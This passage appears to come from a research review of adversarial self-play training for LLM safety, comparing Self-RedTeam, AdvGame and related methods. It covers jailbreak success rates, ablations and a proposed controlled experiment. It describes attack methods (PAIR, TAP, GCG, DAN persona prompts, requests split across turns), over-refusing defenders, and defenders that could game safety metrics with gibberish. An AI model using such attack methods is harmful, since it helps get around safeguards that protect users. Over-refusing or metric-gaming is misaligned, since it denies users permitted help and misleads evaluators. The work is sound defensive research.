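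Self-RedTeam also does unusually badly in these tests. La Malfa and colleagues report that the 7B version lets through 72.6% of disguised requests, while Liu, Wen, Paulus and their colleagues measured rates between 41% and 49% on the same kind of request. Different judges and instructions could explain some of the gap, but the gap still makes the comparison with ABS less certain. The evidence on over-refusal is also unclear, because one of La Malfa and colleagues' tables shows the 7B version of ABS answering 88.4% of plain harmless questions, slightly less than Self-RedTeam, and another shows it answering 91.5%, more than Self-RedTeam.

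The attackers' results are better evidence for separation. La Malfa and colleagues had each attacker rewrite 100 harmful requests and send them to the original Qwen model. At 3B, the ABS attacker succeeded 35% of the time and Self-RedTeam's 18%. At 7B, the rates were 24% and 9%. When each attacker faced the other method's defender, the ABS attackers succeeded 17% and 18% of the time, compared with 6% for Self-RedTeam at both sizes. The ABS attacks were much longer, averaging 233 tokens instead of 59 at 3B, and often wrapped the request in an elaborate scenario. The two methods' attacks were about equally varied in meaning.

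A stronger attacker doesn't always produce a stronger defender, as the 14B results show. Sharing may weaken the attacker, but self-play still clearly puts some pressure on the defender. For Qwen2.5 14B, Liu and colleagues found that plain self-play reduced the success rate of disguised attacks from 74.2% to 27.2%, while training on fixed attacks reduced it only to 51.4%. Self-play should not have had this advantage if the shared attacker had stopped finding useful attacks.

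Separate models also let the designer choose an attacker suited to the job. Paulus and colleagues used a Llama without its safety training as the attacker, because the standard version refused to write attacks. But *Learning to Attack and Defend* found that uncensored models still need training against a defender to attack well. Some of its runs trained a 14B attacker against a 7B defender, which is impossible when both roles share one model.

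Training with separate rewards can take a lot of compute. AdvGame's runs used 16 GPUs for up to 48 hours, or as much as 768 GPU-hours, compared with 8 to 16 for Self-RedTeam. Much of this difference may come from AdvGame's larger judge and the extra answers it samples. ABS needs far less compute, but some of its runs collapsed into nonsense, including long strings of exclamation marks. La Malfa and colleagues found that larger models needed careful tuning to avoid this.

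## Measuring whether a separate attacker reward helped

AdvGame, which replaces inversion with reward swapping, provides the most direct evidence for giving the attacker its own reward. Its defenders let through far fewer attacks than Self-RedTeam's in most tests. But the two systems also differ in their judges, learning algorithms, use of averaged weights and number of models, so the attacker's reward may explain only a small part of the gap.

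### How AdvGame's defenders did

Paulus and colleagues trained defenders from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the plain requests in WildJailbreak, keeping a fifth of the requests for validation. The only disguised requests in the training were those the attacker wrote. The training judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for one defender and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for the other. In the safety tests, GPT-4o decided whether each answer was harmful. As a baseline, Paulus and colleagues used the published Self-RedTeam version of Qwen and trained their own Llama version with the public code.

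The table shows attack success rates on disguised harmful requests from four collections. DAN ("Do Anything Now") is a collection of persona prompts. The last column is the percentage of benign but jailbreak-like WildJailbreak prompts that the model answered.

| Model and training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 38.6 | 100.0 |
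| Qwen, Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| Qwen, AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 1.2 | 94.4 |
| Llama, original | 25.0 | 58.6 | 49.3 | 29.7 | 98.8 |
| Llama, Self-RedTeam | 14.9 | 11.5 | 32.3 | 9.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama, AdvGame | 7.4 | 6.4 | 42.0 | 2.1 | 69.9 |

On Qwen, AdvGame is clearly better than Self-RedTeam. It cuts the attack success rate on HarmBench from 31.6% to 4.7%, while Self-RedTeam cuts it to 16.8%. The model trained with AdvGame still answers 94.4% of the benign prompts.

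The Llama results are mixed. AdvGame's Llama answers only 69.9% of the benign prompts, down from 98.8%, and DAN prompts still succeed 42.0% of the time. Self-RedTeam did better on DAN, as did three other defenses that Paulus and colleagues tested. Those three let through at most 1% of DAN prompts, but they used the slightly older Llama 3.

Averaging the share of harmful WildJailbreak prompts that a defender handles safely with the share of benign ones that it answers gives a rough combined score for safety and over-refusal. Qwen scores 78.7 with Self-RedTeam and 93.0 with AdvGame, while Llama scores 80.7 and 81.8. The equal weighting is arbitrary, but these scores suggest that AdvGame's advantage on disguised WildJailbreak prompts is large for Qwen and very small for Llama.

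Paulus and colleagues attribute Llama's over-refusal to its attacker. They argue that Qwen is the stronger model, so its attacker writes more of the difficult benign prompts that a defender needs to practice on. Self-RedTeam's lower benign compliance on Llama than on Qwen fits this explanation. But in the tests by Liu and colleagues, Llama answered 85.2% of such prompts after plain self-play, so training with a Llama attacker doesn't have to cause this much over-refusal.

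That figure also suggests that the Llama baseline is weaker than Self-RedTeam at its best. In the AdvGame tests, the baseline's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 29.9% to 13.1%, a much larger drop than Liu and colleagues measured. AdvGame raised Llama's win rate to 32.8% and its Arena-Hard score from 33.6% to 41.0%. On Qwen, AdvGame raised the Arena-Hard score from 55.5% to 61.3% but lowered the score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 68.1% to 64.5%. Self-RedTeam lowered the BBH score by about as much.

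AdvGame's defenders also resisted attack programs that adapt to the model. On Qwen, PAIR succeeded on 45.0% of requests before training, 37.2% after Self-RedTeam and 7.2% after AdvGame. For TAP, the rates were 48.8%, 40.3% and 10.0%. AdvGame had no such advantage against GCG, which uses the model's gradients to search for text that jailbreaks it. GCG succeeded 25.3% of the time against AdvGame's Qwen and 23.4% against Self-RedTeam's. Paulus and colleagues accepted this weakness when they chose to concentrate on attacks in natural language.

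### What the ablations can explain

Paulus and colleagues also trained versions of the Qwen system, each with one part of AdvGame changed. The table also includes Self-RedTeam for comparison. All columns except the last show attack success rates.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 61.3 |
| Attacker fixed | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 61.8 |
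| Judge scores answers one at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 | 56.3 |
| No averaging of weights | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 | 60.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 | 52.2 |

Without averaging, AdvGame's defender is worse than Self-RedTeam's on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, even though AdvGame's attacker still has the swapped reward. Scoring answers one at a time removes more than three quarters of AdvGame's lead on HarmBench. Swapping the reward is therefore not enough to produce AdvGame's results on these two tests.

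In the run with the fixed attacker, the attacker learned to write in the required format but not to succeed, so the reward for successful attacks had no influence on the defender. The defender still let through only 5.1% of the HarmBench attacks, an improvement of 26.5 points. Training the attacker to succeed improved that figure by only another 0.4 points. It made more difference on WildJailbreak, where it reduced the attack success rate from 16.6% to 8.5%, and on DAN, where it reduced the rate by about a third.

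These differences compare training the attacker on a swapped reward with not training it at all, so they don't show whether a swapped reward works better than an inverted one. An attacker trained on an inverted reward might have produced an equally good defender, or a worse one than the fixed attacker did if it had spent the run provoking nonsense, as Paulus and colleagues predict.

### The closest comparison with Self-RedTeam

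AdvGame-GRPO, a version of AdvGame, resembles Self-RedTeam much more than the main version does. It trains with GRPO, scores answers one at a time and generates its training examples with the newest models instead of averaged ones. Paulus and colleagues call it the closest algorithm to Self-RedTeam, and say the major differences are its separate models and its rewards that don't sum to zero.

All rows except the last in this table show attack success rates.

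| Test | Qwen, Self-RedTeam | Qwen, AdvGame-GRPO | Llama, Self-RedTeam | Llama, AdvGame-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, disguised | 16.8 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 1.7 |
| HarmBench, plain | 3.8 | 8.4 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| WildJailbreak, disguised | 41.1 | 22.3 | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| DAN | 36.3 | 31.7 | 32.3 | 0.3 |
| PAIR | 37.2 | 15.0 | 23.7 | 7.6 |
| GCG | 23.4 | 32.9 | 25.3 | 9.4 |
| Benign WildJailbreak prompts answered | 98.4 | 93.6 | 72.8 | 45.6 |

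On Qwen, AdvGame-GRPO does much better against disguised WildJailbreak requests and PAIR, but only slightly better on HarmBench's disguised requests, and it does worse on plain harmful requests and against GCG. On Llama, AdvGame-GRPO's over-refusal outweighs its gain in safety. It scores 72.1 on the average of safety and benign compliance used above, well below Self-RedTeam's 80.7. The swapped reward is supposed to make the attacker search for benign prompts that the defender wrongly refuses, so the over-refusal on Llama counts against it.

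Even here, several things change at once. Self-RedTeam rewards the defender for simply refusing harmful requests, while AdvGame uses a much larger judge that favors deflections. This could explain why the Qwen defender became worse at handling plain harmful requests, since a helpful deflection can leak more harmful information than a refusal. Whether the attacker and defender share a model may matter less at this size, since Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play did about as well as Self-RedTeam on Qwen2.5 7B.

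The effects of other design choices also depend on the learning algorithm. Averaging greatly improved the main version of AdvGame but made AdvGame-GRPO worse. The attack success rate rose from 14.9% to 33.6% on HarmBench and from 31.7% to 63.7% on DAN, leaving the trained defender less safe than the original Qwen. The effect of reward swapping may also differ between algorithms.

### The missing experiment

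None of the remaining ablations in AdvGame's appendix inverts the attacker's reward. They change the size of the judge, whether the attacker reasons before writing, and whether the judge compares attacks by the defender's better answers. For AdvGame-GRPO, they change the type of judge and the averaging.

No other published work appears to change only the attacker's reward in a language model trained with both an attacker and a defender. Wen and colleagues removed the attacker from MAGIC in one ablation and changed how it starts in another, but kept the reward the same in both. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) compares training against a learning defender with training against a frozen one, which doesn't test the attacker's reward either.

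*Learning to Attack and Defend* shows that exactly opposed scores on harmful requests can also produce a strong defender. Its Qwen2.5-7B defender let through 8.1% of HarmBench attacks after training with a 7B attacker and 4.7% after training with a 14B attacker. AdvGame's figure was also 4.7%.

The match is less exact than it looks because *Learning to Attack and Defend* copied its figures for AdvGame and Self-RedTeam from Paulus and colleagues instead of testing those defenders again. The untrained Qwen let through 18.8% of HarmBench attacks in the new tests, compared with 31.6% in the AdvGame tests. The 31.6% was for disguised requests, and Paulus and colleagues measured 11.9% for plain ones, so the two teams may have used different mixes of prompts as well as different judges. Relative to its own starting point, the defender in *Learning to Attack and Defend* let through 75% fewer attacks,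 while AdvGame's let through 85% fewer.

The paper's apparent lead on over-refusal also comes from a difference in the untrained model's scores. Its defender with the 7B attacker answers 95.6% of the benign prompts in XSTest, a test of harmless questions that contain alarming words, while AdvGame's answers 81.2%. But the untrained model scored 95.6% in the paper's tests and 82.4% in AdvGame's, so neither method changed the rate much.

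Outside language models, PAIRED comes closest to the missing test by comparing regret with an inverted reward in mazes, but regret isn't a goal of the attacker's own. Guo and colleagues did change the attacker's goal in simulated games, but they also introduced a new function for optimising it, so the goal alone may not explain their attackers' better results.

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast As a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and Pappas, 2023) argues against zero-sum training for networks that learn from deliberately altered data. The paper supports the general idea of non-zero-sum training, but altering an input is too different from writing prompts with a language model to settle whether a separate attacker reward helped in AdvGame.

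### How to run a fair test

A designer could start from AdvGame's public code and change only the rule for picking the attacker's winning prompt. When both prompts are faithful, the original and modified rules would pick the winner as follows.

| Seed | Winner with swapped rewards | Winner with inverted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Prompt that draws the more compliant answer | Prompt that draws the worse deflection |
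| Benign | Prompt that draws the better deflection | Prompt that draws the less compliant answer |

This requires changing two lines of the published algorithm. The defender's reward, the judge, the faithfulness check, the averaging, the starting models and the number of steps all stay the same. A third version with a fixed attacker would show whether training the attacker with either reward is better than not training it.

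In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, the attacker works on the same 96 harmful requests throughout a run. Text quality decides only whether an attack is valid, and the reward depends only on success. A comparison of rewards should keep conditions constant in the same way, by giving every version the same seeds and the same rule for valid attacks.

Paulus and colleagues tuned AdvGame's settings extensively. The inverted version needs as much tuning, or it may perform worse simply because the settings suit the swapped reward.

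For each attack, the designer should record separately whether it achieved the attacker's goal and how much it lowered the defender's reward. For harmful seeds, the goal is to get the harmful information. If Paulus and colleagues are right, the inverted attacker will greatly lower the defender's reward while getting little harmful information. If the attacks rank in nearly the same order on both scores, inversion is a reasonable approximation for that system.

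*Trident* (2026), a study of attacks on automated cyber defenses, makes a similar comparison. As its attacker's reward rose during training, the defender's reward fell, with a rank correlation of −0.73 in one environment, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. The paper checks this only for training as a whole. Individual attacks could still help the attacker without hurting the defender, or the reverse, so a test of inversion has to compare the two rewards for each attack.

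The designer also has to count nonsense answers, which the usual safety tests miss. Those tests measure how often the model gives harmful answers to harmful prompts and how often it refuses benign ones, so a defender that replied to every prompt with gibberish could get a perfect score on both. That defender would score badly on Arena-Hard, but one that produced nonsense only under attack would not. A separate classifier, checked by hand on a sample, should sort answers to harmful seeds into harmful compliance, deflection, refusal and nonsense, and answers to benign seeds into useful answers, refusals and nonsense.

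Over-refusal should be measured separately, because a defender can appear safe by refusing most prompts, including benign ones. LifelongSA, one of the defenses that Paulus and colleagues tested on Llama 3, let through 0.1% of the disguised harmful WildJailbreak prompts but answered only 11.2% of the benign ones. When two defenders refuse benign prompts at different rates, the designer should compare their safety at similar levels of benign compliance, for example by choosing a checkpoint from each run that answers about 90% of benign prompts.

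Each finished defender should then be tested against attacks that played no part in its training, including PAIR, TAP, GCG, prompts written by people, and attacks from the other versions' final attackers. The attacker that a defender trained with isn't a fair test. With ten attempts per request, AdvGame's attacker succeeded on 55.6% of requests against the original Qwen and 40.9% against Self-RedTeam's defender, but on only 11.3% against the defender it had trained with.

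The attacks should also include multi-turn conversations. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces and combine the answers. A judge that scores each exchange separately can miss the harm, so the judge has to see the whole conversation.

A judge from outside the training run should score all the defenders on the same prompts. Combining results from different papers can be misleading, as with the two HarmBench figures for the untrained Qwen, 18.8% and 31.6%. Training metrics can't replace this test. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction*, the defender passed every check on its latest training pairs towards the end of the run, yet 57% to 65% of the attacker's attempts still succeeded.

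Finally, the designer has to repeat each version with different random seeds, because results vary between runs. *Learning to Attack and Defend* repeated its full method three times, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points on HarmBench and 5.4 on WildJailbreak. When the researchers combined the raw scores without normalising each channel, the standard deviations rose to 5.0 and 14.9 points. Paulus and colleagues don't report the spread for AdvGame. If its runs vary by a similar amount, the 1.9-point gap between Self-RedTeam and AdvGame-GRPO on Qwen's HarmBench score could easily be luck.

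The number of runs needed for each version is roughly

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the difference that the designer wants to detect. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Suppose the designer wants to detect 8.1 points on WildJailbreak, the difference that training the attacker made in AdvGame. With a standard deviation of 5.4 points, this takes about seven runs of each version. With 14.9 points, it takes 53.

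Seven runs each of the swapped and inverted versions would take almost 10,800 GPU-hours at AdvGame's maximum of 768 GPU-hours per run. A designer with less compute could train adapters instead of whole models, and run a few trials first to measure how much the results vary.
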